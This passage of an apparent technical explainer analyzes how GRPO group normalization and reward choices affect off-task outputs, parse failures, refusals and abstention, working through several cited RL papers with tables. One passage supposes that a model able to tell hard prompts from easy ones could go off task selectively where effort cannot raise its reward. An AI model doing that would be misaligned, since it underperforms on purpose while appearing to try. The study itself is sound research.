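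Most of this imbalance would exist under any policy gradient. By the softmax result derived earlier, an off-task output's logit falls on average by its probability times the policy's average reward. That is 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 for the hard prompt and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for the easy one. Scoring outputs relative to their group also makes the penalty uneven. At a solve rate of 1%, 93 out of 100 off-task outputs get no penalty and the other seven get a penalty of at least 0.38.

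So a model that goes off task only on problems it can't solve is under very little direct pressure to stop. Training on easier prompts may help, since the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. But a model that can tell hard problems from easy ones could learn to stay on task only where that can increase its reward.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* argues that a wrong answer to an easy prompt gets too small a penalty on average, even in mixed groups. At a solve rate of 90%, the shortfall is small in groups of eight. A zero's centred reward averages −0.79 instead of the exact −0.9, because of the factor of 7/8 explained earlier.

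### Scoring off-task outputs below zero

If the trainer can detect off-task outputs, it can give a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failed attempt and −1 for an off-task output. In a group with one success, six failures and one off-task output, the mean reward is 0 and σ is √(2/8) = 0.5. The success then gets an advantage of +2, each failure gets 0 and the off-task output gets −2. The table compares this with two other groups and with two milder rules.

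| Group of eight | Reward if off-task | Success | Failure | Off-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 failures, 1 off-task | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 7 failures, 1 off-task | −0.1 | – | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 7 failures, 1 off-task | −1 | – | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 1 success, 6 failures, 1 off-task | 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 success, 6 failures, 1 off-task | −0.1 | +2.63 | −0.33 | −0.63 |
| 1 success, 6 failures, 1 off-task | −1 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
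| 4 successes, 3 failures, 1 off-task | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 successes, 3 failures, 1 off-task | −0.1 | +1.00 | −0.95 | −1.14 |
| 4 successes, 3 failures, 1 off-task | −1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |

Under the −1 rule, a failure with a reward of 0 can have a positive, zero or negative advantage. With s successes and u off-task outputs in a group of G, the mean is (s − u)/G, and the advantage of each failure is

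(u − s) / √(G(s + u) − (s − u)²)

The update therefore makes failures more likely when off-task outputs outnumber successes, has no effect on them when the numbers are equal, and makes them less likely when successes are more common. Even when failures are still penalized, the −1 reduces the penalty. With four successes, the penalty on each failure falls from 1 to 0.54, because the off-task output's −1 lowers the mean reward and widens the spread.

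The two milder rules show that the size of the penalty matters only in some groups. In a group with four successes, a penalty of 0.1 gives the off-task output an advantage only slightly below that of the failures. In a group with no successes, a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect as a penalty of 1, because the penalty is then the only difference between the rewards and σ shrinks in proportion to it. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) states the general rule that when one reward differs from G − 1 equal ones, the advantages are those of a full hit or miss, however small the difference.

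An off-task penalty of 0.1, chosen to stay secondary to correctness, therefore still produces full-size advantages on prompts that the model never solves. *EFRame* (2025) describes the same problem with bonuses for format or length. When every answer in a group is wrong, these bonuses determine the advantages, and GRPO may reinforce a wrong answer for being shorter. The paper uses binary rewards wherever possible for this reason.

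Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested how much damage such a small term can do. He trained language-model agents on multi-step tasks with a reward of 10 for success, a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions and a small extra reward for predicting the next observation. In groups where every attempt failed, only the small terms differed. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, agents trained with the prediction reward learned to predict almost perfectly, but their success rate fell to 1% or less at all three weights he tested, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.1. When he removed only the division by σ, the agents performed as well as those without the prediction reward.

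All of Wang's baseline runs also included the penalty for invalid actions, under the same normalization, and none of them collapsed, so an amplified penalty on off-task behaviour is not necessarily harmful. Wang attributes the collapse to the prediction reward, which kept varying within the group as long as the agent visited varied states. Once an agent stops taking invalid actions, the penalty no longer varies within the group, and dividing by σ has no differences to amplify.

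Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would keep a small penalty small. If that standard deviation is 0.4 and a group contains seven failures and one off-task output with a penalty of 0.1, each failure gets an advantage of +0.03 and the off-task output gets −0.22.

Errors in detecting off-task outputs have large effects under group normalization. Suppose all eight outputs are failed attempts and the detector wrongly flags one of them. That output gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, whereas all eight would get 0 with correct detection. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) analyses a related error, a reward of 1 for flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. One such error distorts the advantage of every output in the group, and the distortion is largest when nearly all outputs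 get the same reward.

### The limit on a single output's penalty

In GRPO, no advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1) in size, which is about 2.65 when G = 8. Lowering the off-task reward to −100 therefore can't strengthen an advantage that is already −2.65.

To prove this, write dᵢ = rᵢ − m for the distance of each reward from the mean. The distances sum to zero, so the distance dⱼ of any one output equals minus the sum of the other G − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of G − 1 numbers is at most G − 1 times the sum of their squares. All G squares add up to Gσ², so

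dⱼ² ≤ (G − 1) · (Gσ² − dⱼ²)

Collecting the dⱼ² terms gives G · dⱼ² ≤ (G − 1) · Gσ², and therefore

|dⱼ| / σ ≤ √(G − 1)

An output's normalized advantage reaches its maximum magnitude, √(G − 1), only when the other G − 1 rewards are all the same. For G = 8 this limit is 2.65, and a single off-task output among seven failures with zero reward reaches it with any negative reward. With the sample standard deviation, the limit is (G − 1)/√G, or 2.47 for G = 8.

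Here, G is the number of rewards used to compute the mean and σ, which is not always the number of attempts. Wang's trainer sampled four attempts per task but pooled the rewards from all their steps, up to 200 values. The limit on an advantage's size is about 14 for 200 values, compared with 1.5 for four, and he measured advantages of 7 to 9.

Giving off-task outputs a lower reward changes the advantages of the other outputs. The table shows the group with four successes, three failures and one off-task output.

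| Reward if off-task | Success | Failure | Off-task | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 | 1.44 |
| −4 | +0.63 | 0 | −2.53 | 0.63 |
| −10 | +0.50 | +0.21 | −2.62 | 0.28 |
| −100 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 | 0.03 |

In a group where half the outputs are right, giving off-task outputs a reward of −100 makes the update raise wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Lowering that reward from −10 to −100 adds only 0.03 to the off-task penalty in the update, but it removes nine tenths of the remaining gap between right and wrong answers.

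*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound and the general form of this pattern. As one reward falls without limit, its advantage approaches −√(G − 1), while the other advantages approach +1/√(G − 1) and the differences among them vanish. The paper also shows that replacing the mean with a more robust centre, such as the median, doesn't solve the problem. If σ still includes the extreme reward, the differences among the other outputs still vanish, and if σ excludes it, the extreme output's own weight can grow without limit. The proposed method therefore compresses large distances before normalizing them.

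Dr. GRPO has no such bound. With an off-task reward of −100, the advantages in this group are +13 for a success, +12 for a failed attempt and −88 for the off-task output. The gap between success and failure stays at 1, while the off-task advantage is 88 times that size.

### Should a failed attempt rise above an off-task output?

When the model never solves a prompt, rewarding off-task outputs less than failed attempts at least gives GRPO a training signal. The model also has to attempt the problem before it can find the right answer by chance.

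What the model learns from such a group depends on how varied the failures are, just as it does when the update makes failures less likely. If seven wrong solutions differ, the update mainly reinforces what they have in common, such as working on the problem, but if they are copies of one wrong answer, it reinforces that answer.

This reinforcement fades gradually as off-task outputs become rarer, and stops when they disappear, because every output in the group then gets the same score. On a prompt the model never solves, if 5% of its outputs are off-task, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one. If 1% are off-task, 8% of groups do.

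*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues against giving any failed output a positive advantage. When the baseline is the group's mean reward, an objectively wrong output gets a positive advantage if the others in its group are bad enough. This happens most early in training and on hard tasks, where most outputs fail. The paper expects such updates to make the model settle too early on what it already does.

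In their own task, the model rated two candidate solutions. The reward was 1 or 0.5 if it rated the correct one higher, −1 if it slightly preferred the wrong one or rated them equally, and −2 if it strongly preferred the wrong one. An output with no usable ratings also scored −2. In one example, a wrong judgement with a reward of −1 came from a group with a mean of −1.125, so its centred reward was +0.125. A group with seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would have this mean. Lowering every reward by 1 in the group of seven failures and one off-task output gives the same rewards. In a representative batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the outputs were failures with a positive advantage.

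Their alternative, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), uses the group mean or a fixed correctness threshold as the baseline, whichever is higher. The table applies this baseline to the 1/0/−1 rule, without dividing by σ. Each cell gives the advantage of a failed attempt, then that of the off-task output.

| Group of eight | Group mean | CoRPO, threshold 0 | CoRPO, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
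| 7 failures, 1 off-task | +0.125, −0.875 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| 1 success, 6 failures, 1 off-task | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| 4 successes, 3 failures, 1 off-task | −0.375, −1.375 | −0.375, −1.375 | −0.5, −1.5 |

A threshold of 0 doesn't penalize failures on prompts that the model rarely solves, but it still pushes off-task outputs down. A threshold of 0.5 gives a failure the same penalty in all three groups. It also gives −0.5 to every output in a group of eight plain failures, which carries the risks of pushing down a whole group when there is no better output to push up.

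The objection to positive weights is weaker if the concern is which outputs become more likely on average. Suppose the policy fails with probability 7/8, goes off task with probability 1/8 and never succeeds. By the softmax result, the average logit change is then +0.11 for failure and −0.11 for going off task. This holds even under CoRPO with a threshold of 0.5, where both kinds of output have negative weights. Failures still become more likely because off-task outputs have a more negative weight.

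In a single update, CoRPO's higher baseline does make the model less likely to commit to a wrong answer it has just sampled, the effect that Chung and colleagues found in their bandit experiments. This is stronger support for Garg and colleagues' worry that the model settles too early than for the principle that failed attempts must never be reinforced.

Qwen3-8B was trained to judge either coding or maths answers, and each resulting model was tested on both. The table gives average accuracy over 16 samples per problem.

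| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

GRPO scored about 1.5 points higher on the kind of task each model was trained on. CoRPO scored about 1.5 points higher on one transfer test and 0.2 points higher on the other, which is weak evidence of a general advantage. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcing failures, because CoRPO weakens the reinforcement of successes too. In a group with a mean reward of −1.125, it cuts the advantage of a fully correct output from +2.125 to +1.

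Garg and colleagues limit their principle to tasks where correctness is objective but the reward levels are poorly calibrated. In their task, a step from −2 to −1 often means only that the model was less confident in a wrong verdict. Their objection is stronger when the model keeps repeating one wrong answer than when it moves from an irrelevant reply to an honest attempt, a change in behaviour that a designer may well want to reward.

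### A penalty computed from the other outputs

A trainer can also leave off-task outputs out of the mean and σ, so they can't raise the failures' advantages, and give them a separate penalty. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) does this for outputs that a parser can't read. It trains models to predict past events, such as stock returns or court rulings, using only information from before a cutoff date. Each output must list its evidence with dates in a fixed format so a checker can count claims from after the cutoff.

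This penalty followed two failed versions. In the first, the penalty for malformed outputs was too weak compared with the push against late information, and the share of unparseable outputs rose from 2% to over 90% by step 200. The second had no upper limit on the format penalty, and negative weights came to outweigh positive ones by a factor of 11 to 99. Training on a different model deteriorated from step 35 and stopped at step 63.

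The final rule first computes advantages for the valid outputs and then sets the penalty for the unparseable ones:

- If no output is valid, all advantages are 0.
- If one output is valid, it gets 0 and the others get −1.
- If two or more are valid, each unparseable output gets the larger of two numbers: the lowest valid advantage minus 1, and −5 times the highest valid advantage.

The first number puts unparseable outputs below the worst valid one. The second is a cap that keeps the penalty from growing too large when the valid outputs have only small positive advantages. Zhang and Stadie say that the rule always ranks unparseable outputs strictly last, but with 0/1 rewards the cap can break that order. The table assumes seven valid outputs and one unparseable output.

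| Valid outputs | Success | Failure | Unparseable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 failures | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 success, 6 failures | +2.45 | −0.41 | −1.41 |
| 4 successes, 3 failures | +0.87 | −1.15 | −2.15 |
| 6 successes, 1 failure | +0.41 | −2.45 | −2.04 |
| 7 successes | 0 | – | 0 |

The rule keeps the intended order in the second and third rows, and no failure gets a positive advantage in any row. With six successes, the cap is −5 × 0.41 = −2.04, so the parse failure gets a lighter penalty than the wrong answer. When all valid outputs score the same, the highest advantage is 0, so the cap is also 0 and the parse failure gets no penalty. This happens in the group with seven successes, where plain GRPO would give the parse failure −2.65. *TEMPO*'s rewards have many levels, so exact ties are probably rarer than under a 0/1 rule.

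Long parse failures are penalized less because they often contain useful reasoning with a formatting error at the end. The stated formula halves the penalty at maximum length, although in the accompanying text it falls to 30%. Even halving the penalty can change the ranking. With four successes and three failures, a parse failure of maximum length would get −1.08, slightly better than the −1.15 for a wrong answer in the correct format.

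Training stopped deteriorating after Zhang and Stadie introduced the cap and the discount. In the same revision, they also lowered the sampling temperature, changed the clipping limit and removed some weights from the advantages, so the improvement may have other causes.

Without the cap, the order would hold in every row of the table. The parse failure would get −1 when the valid outputs tie and −3.45 when six of the seven are right. In the second case, the penalty would be more than eight times the advantage of a correct output. In *TEMPO*'s groups of 12, with ten of eleven valid outputs right, the ratio would be 13, which is within the range Zhang and Stadie recorded before their second version failed.

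## What have experiments shown about refusals and invalid outputs that score zero?

Training usually makes refusals and invalid outputs rare when they score 0 and other outputs can score higher. Refusals become rare even under a method that doesn't use groups, so group normalization can't be the only cause. If 0 instead lies between the scores for wrong and right answers, training can make refusals more or less common, depending on how often the model's attempts succeed.

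### Refusals at the bottom of the scale

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A correct answer received a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both received 0. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as a maths problem missing a necessary number.

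After training, the models almost always answered even unanswerable problems. On UMWP, a set of such word problems, training lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate from 30% to 8%, and the other three trained models refused at most 1% of the time. Song and colleagues report that training can cut refusals by more than 80%, and they call this drop the *hallucination tax*.

These experiments used PPO with a learned critic and sampled one output per prompt, so there was no group to normalize over. With their settings, a token's advantage is roughly the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point in the output. If the critic predicts a 50% chance of success at the start, the first token of a refusal gets an advantage of about −0.5. Once the text has clearly become a refusal, the prediction should be close to 0, and so should the penalty. GRPO would instead give every token of the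 refusal the same negative advantage.

Refusals became rare despite this difference, as the earlier softmax result predicts for any baseline. The experiment is therefore evidence about zero rewards in general but doesn't test group normalization.

The standard training data contained no deliberately unanswerable problems. Training penalized the models for refusing solvable problems, and they then refused unanswerable ones less often too, which suggests that they had learned to avoid replying "I don't know" in general.

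Song and colleagues next replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by another model, o3-mini. A refusal scored 1 on these problems, and any answer scored 0. The table compares standard training with this mixture. SelfAware contains factual questions, and SUM contains unanswerable maths problems made the same way as those used in training.

| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Refusals, SUM | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
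|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 57% → 47% |

Song and colleagues say that the mixture restores refusals, but it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the UMWP problems well above its original level, from 30% before any reinforcement learning to 85% after training on the mixture.

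The small maths model barely changed when unanswerable questions made up 10% of its training data, but at 30% it refused about 90% of such questions. A likely reason for the small change at 10% is that the model rarely refused during training. A reward for refusing has no effect until the model samples a refusal.

The accuracy losses on AMC 2023 are large in percentage points, but the test has only 40 problems, so ten points correspond to four problems. Some of the loss may come from refusals to answer solvable problems, which the accuracy figures don't separate from wrong answers. The reward rule can encourage such refusals. If 10% of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, always refusing gets an average reward of 0.1, and always attempting gets 0.9 times the solve rate. Refusing therefore gets a higher average reward on any kind of problem that the model solves less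 than 11% of the time.

When half the training problems are unanswerable, a model that can't tell which ones they are would score at least as well by refusing everything. But training on that mixture lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable tests only from about 55% to 45%, so the model must have learned to recognize most of the unanswerable problems.

### Separating "I don't know" from a wrong answer

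*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question by using GRPO to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with two reward rules. The binary rule gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which is equivalent under GRPO to 1 and 0. The ternary rule gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table gives the results as percentages of CRAG questions when the prompt included retrieved documents. The last column is the remainder after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

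| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| | binary | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| | ternary | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 49.0 | 38.4 | 12.6 |
| | binary | 53.7 | 45.3 | 1.0 |
| | ternary | 50.4 | 17.3 | 32.3 |

Abstention almost disappeared under the binary rule, as it had under PPO. The ternary rule made it more common than it was before training. Llama's rate of correct answers was 3.7 points lower under the ternary rule than under the binary rule, and its rate of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower.

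In the ternary rule, the advantage of an abstention depends on the other outputs in its group, although Wei and colleagues call its reward of 0 neutral. As in the three-level groups discussed earlier, an output with the middle reward gets a negative advantage when the higher reward is more common than the lower one. The next table shows this for groups of eight with two abstentions.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstention, binary rule | Abstention, ternary rule |
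|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | +1.73 |
| 1 | 5 | −0.38 | +0.71 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.71 |
| 6 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The last row has no wrong answers, so the two rules differ only in the value of the lower reward. GRPO therefore penalizes an abstention as heavily under the ternary rule as under the binary one.

Wei and colleagues sort groups into "pro-abstention" groups, which contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and "anti-abstention" groups, which contain an abstention and at least one correct answer. During training with the ternary rule, the share of abstentions rose in pro-abstention groups and fell in anti-abstention groups. The second label is too broad, because a group with one correct answer and five wrong ones counts as anti-abstention even though its abstentions get an advantage of +0.71.

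### The accuracy at which abstaining breaks even

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use expected rewards to derive when abstaining is better than attempting an answer. If the model's attempts are right with probability p, an attempt earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Abstaining earns 0, so it is the better choice when p is below 50%.

The same calculation works for any abstention reward r between −1 and 1. Suppose a group has c correct answers and w wrong ones, and let p̂ = c/(c + w) be the share of attempts that are correct. The other G − c − w outputs abstain. The attempts average 2p̂ − 1, and the distance of an abstention from the group mean m is

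r − m = ((c + w)/G) · (r − (2p̂ − 1))

An abstention's advantage is positive exactly when p̂ is below (1 + r)/2. The number of abstentions affects the size of the advantage but not its sign. With r = 0, the threshold is 50%. With r = −1, which is the binary rule, the threshold is 0%, so an abstention can never get a positive advantage.

By the softmax result, any policy gradient method, group-based or not, has the same threshold on average, with the true p in place of p̂. A group only estimates p from a few attempts. If the model is right in 40% of its attempts, abstaining is better on average. But in a group with six attempts, correct answers outnumber wrong ones 18% of the time, and GRPO then makes abstaining less likely.

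*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied r in GRPO training with groups of eight. It used MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, and added "I Don't Know" as a fifth. The table compares the results with the threshold from the formula.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even accuracy | Granite 2B: correct / abstained | Qwen 4B: correct / abstained |
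|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 0% | 60.6% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 78% | 55.7% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 41% |

The formula fits this pattern well. Before training, Granite was right in 48% of its attempts and Qwen in 71%. A reward of 0 for abstaining puts the threshold just above Granite's average and well below Qwen's, and Granite abstained almost five times as often as Qwen. At −0.5, the threshold is 25%, the success rate of a blind guess among four options. Abstaining then has no advantage even over guessing, and neither model abstained.

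Granite abstained 100% of the time at a reward of 0.3, and this behavior is also hard to undo. A group of eight abstentions gives the model no signal to start answering again, even on questions it could learn to answer.

The test set had only about 100 questions, so a measured rate of 16% could easily be off by seven points. That error is small compared with the gap between 16% and 78%, but it means the rates at −0.25 can't be distinguished from both models' abstention rate of roughly 7% before training.

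Jha and colleagues also found cases that the threshold doesn't explain. In one, they fine-tuned Granite to abstain on the questions it had answered wrongly, then trained it with GRPO. On MedMCQA, this version abstained 4% to 8% of the time at every abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.1, although only about half of the answers it attempted were right. At a reward of 0.1, the threshold is 55%, so the formula predicts much more abstention.

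On open-ended maths problems, the starting model mattered more than the reward. When Jha and colleagues gave untrained Granite the option to abstain, it did so in only 0.03% of its answers, which means about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain an abstention. After GRPO with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, its abstention rate was 0%. A version they had first taught to abstain, trained with the same reward, abstained on 81.2% of the problems and answered only 8.6% correctly. With a reward of 0 instead, that version abstained on 96.1%.

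### Is zero the right reward for abstaining?

Wei and colleagues compared three abstention rewards for Llama on CRAG. They scored each model by its truthfulness, defined as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |
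| +0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 |

They conclude that the neutral reward gives the best balance. This is partly because the score also counts an abstention as 0, matching one of the three training rules. If each abstention counted as half a correct answer, the model trained with +0.5 would lead, 51.6 to 49.2. If each counted as −0.5, the model trained with 0 would still lead, 25.2 to 23.1. The best reward therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

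A ternary rule also depends on the verifier accepting correct answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with simple rules, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. The rules may have rejected so many correct answers that measured accuracy fell below the threshold at which answering earns more than abstaining. For example, if 60% of attempts are right but the verifier accepts only three quarters of those, measured accuracy is 45%, and abstaining earns more than answering even though the model is usually right.

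Another approach rewards abstention only on questions the model can't answer. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers per training question and labelled a question as unknown to the model if none was correct. On those questions, abstaining earned +1 and any other response earned −1. This raised truthfulness from 20.8 to 27.4 when added to the binary rule, but lowered it from 37.2 to 32.7 when added to the ternary rule. They attribute the decline to the fixed labels, which become outdated as the model learns.

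### Making the reward depend on difficulty

Pan and colleagues estimate a question's difficulty from each group of attempts instead of using fixed labels. They argue that an abstention should earn 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The reward is therefore +1 if all attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. They say the ternary rule treats all questions as equally difficult because it always gives an abstention 0.

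However, the new reward leaves the threshold at 50%, since abstaining earns 1 − 2p̂ and attempting earns 2p̂ − 1. It doubles the difference between them, from 1 − 2p̂ to 2(1 − 2p̂). The ternary rule already adapts to difficulty, because GRPO compares the 0 for abstaining with the group's mean.

Pan and colleagues also found that, on hard questions, using the new reward directly raises the group's mean, which reduces the advantage of a correct answer. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention would earn +0.67, and the correct answer's advantage would fall from +2.12 to +1.54. In their test, using the reward directly lowered average accuracy from 67.07 to 66.31 and raised the abstention F1 score from 72.45 to 72.60. This score combines how many unanswerable questions the model declines with how many of its abstentions are justified.

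The TIAR method leaves the ternary rewards unchanged and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention after normalization. In the example, each abstention goes from +0.71 to +1.37, while the correct answer stays at +2.12. The adjustment always has the same sign as the abstention's ternary advantage, so it makes that advantage larger in magnitude. It also means that the advantages in the group no longer sum to zero.

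They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps on 656 CRAG questions, with groups of eight, and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 datasets. On one representative dataset from each of six categories, the F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Llama, ternary | Llama, TIAR | Qwen, ternary | Qwen, TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known Unknowns | 95.8 | 97.9 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| BBQ | 84.5 | 84.6 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
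| FreshQA | 74.7 | 74.5 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| UMWP | 78.9 | 77.6 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| QAQA | 58.0 | 58.2 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| KUQ (controversial) | 74.8 | 76.2 | 86.7 | 87.2 |

The paper claims the best results in five of six categories, but this holds only if we combine both models' wins and count ties with other methods. For Llama, TIAR beat the ternary rule on 17 of the 31 datasets. Tossing a coin for each dataset would give 17 or more wins 36% of the time.

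All these results come from single training runs, and a test of weaker adjustments suggests that runs can differ considerably. Llama's accuracy on FreshQA was 54% without any adjustment, 37% with the adjustment multiplied by 0.3, and 56% with it multiplied by 0.5. Pan and colleagues conclude that a small adjustment destabilizes training, but random variation between runs could also explain the dip at 0.3. Either way, the experiments don't show a reliable gain over the fixed 0.

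### Invalid outputs that score 0 or −1

For outputs that a program can't read, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, compared a reward of 0 with a reward of −1. Their models had to turn a text description of a business process into a diagram in a structured format. A valid diagram earned the average of three quality scores between 0 and 1:

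- *syntactic quality*, the share of 16 modelling rules that it follows
- *pragmatic quality*, how easy it is to understand, measured by 15 indicators of complexity
- *semantic quality*, its similarity to a reference diagram

They first fine-tuned each model on 1,552 examples, then trained it with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), using groups of four outputs. GSPO computes advantages as GRPO does but applies the probability ratio and clipping to whole outputs. The table gives the results on 105 test descriptions, with quality averaged over the valid outputs only.

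| Model | Reward if invalid | Valid outputs | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuning only | 36 | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 |
| | −1 | 102 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 |
| | 0 | 99 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | fine-tuning only | 78 | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 |
| | −1 | 101 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |
| | 0 | 104 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 |

A reward of 0 removed invalid outputs about as well as a reward of −1. This is expected under group normalization, because invalid outputs scored far below valid ones with either reward.

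For Qwen, the difference was in the quality of the valid outputs. When invalid outputs scored 0, syntactic quality fell to 0.750 and hardly varied between descriptions (standard deviation 0.002). Rombach and colleagues infer that the model had converged on one simple template for every process. They suggest that a score of −1 had prevented this by forcing the model to produce valid outputs for many kinds of process, which requires varied structures.

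That explanation doesn't fit the table well. The template was valid for 104 of 105 descriptions, so a penalty for invalid outputs did little to discourage it. A third configuration kept the −1 but gave semantic quality 60% of the weight. Qwen's final pragmatic score (0.962) and semantic score (0.548) were almost the same as with the template, although its syntactic score was higher at 0.816.

Their explanation for Llama has a similar problem. Only 36 of Llama's 105 outputs were valid after fine-tuning, compared with 78 for Qwen, yet they say the penalty had no effect because Llama rarely produced invalid outputs by then.

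The template also wasn't the best policy under the reward that produced it, which was 0 for invalid outputs. Under that reward, the Qwen model trained with −1 averages 0.76 over all 105 descriptions, and the template model averages 0.75.

The advantage formula suggests another possible mechanism, which is an inference that Rombach and colleagues didn't test. Take a group of eight with three valid outputs at 0.9, four at 0.7 and one invalid output:

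| Reward if invalid | Output at 0.9 | Output at 0.7 | Invalid output | Gap between valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.77 | +0.05 | −2.49 | 0.73 |
| −1 | +0.56 | +0.23 | −2.61 | 0.33 |

Lowering the reward from 0 to −1 barely changes the penalty on the invalid output, which is already close to the limit of 2.65 for a group of eight. But it more than halves the gap in advantage between better and worse valid outputs, just as lowering the reward for off-task outputs did earlier. The same happens in a group of four, the size used in the experiment. With valid rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the invalid output's advantage goes from −1.68 to −1.72, and the gap shrinks from 0.59 to 0.26.

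A reward of 0 for invalid outputs therefore makes the model respond more strongly to quality differences in groups that contain one. If simpler diagrams are the easiest way to improve quality, as Rombach and colleagues argue, Qwen may have moved toward them faster and stopped exploring sooner. With a reward of −1, the weaker response to quality differences would have left more time to find better structures.

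This mechanism can't be the whole explanation either. It works only in groups that contain both valid and invalid outputs, so it should have affected Llama at least as much as Qwen early in training. If every description were equally difficult, about 80% of Llama's groups and about 70% of Qwen's would have contained both at the start. Yet Llama's results were nearly the same under both rules.

Random variation between training runs is a serious alternative explanation for the difference between the two rules. Rombach and colleagues implemented the −1 rule twice, in separate code that computes the same reward. For fine-tuned Llama, the two versions differed by 0.059 in syntactic quality on the same descriptions. Without fine-tuning, one version scored 0.839 with 39 valid outputs and the other scored 0.664 with 88. That gap of 0.175 is larger than the 0.138 gap between Qwen's scores under the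 two rules. The paper's significance tests don't address this variation, because they compare two trained models over many descriptions and don't estimate how much a second training run would differ.

The effect on Qwen appeared twice, which is the strongest evidence that it is real. Without fine-tuning, the reward of 0 again gave lower syntactic quality than −1 (0.784 compared with 0.875) and slightly higher pragmatic quality (0.935 compared with 0.920). For Llama without fine-tuning, syntactic quality was instead higher with a reward of 0 than with −1 (0.850 compared with 0.664).

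## What does pushing down zero-reward samples do to the model's other outputs?

Pushing down a zero-reward sample moves its probability mostly to outputs that were already likely. Training on failures alone has therefore worked best on models whose likely alternatives included the right answer, and it has done little for weaker models. Pushing down a sample can also make correct answers less likely if they contain the same text.

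### Where the lost probability goes

The softmax rule from earlier applies at every token, so a negative weight lowers the sampled token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose the model has written "so the total is" and four numbers could come next. It samples one, the solution turns out wrong, and the sampled token gets a weight of −1. The table shows how each number's log-probability changes, in units of the step size.

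| Next token | Probability | If the model sampled 12 | If the model sampled 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | −0.365 | +0.185 |
| 14 | 30% | +0.435 | −0.015 |
| 15 | 15% | +0.285 | −0.165 |
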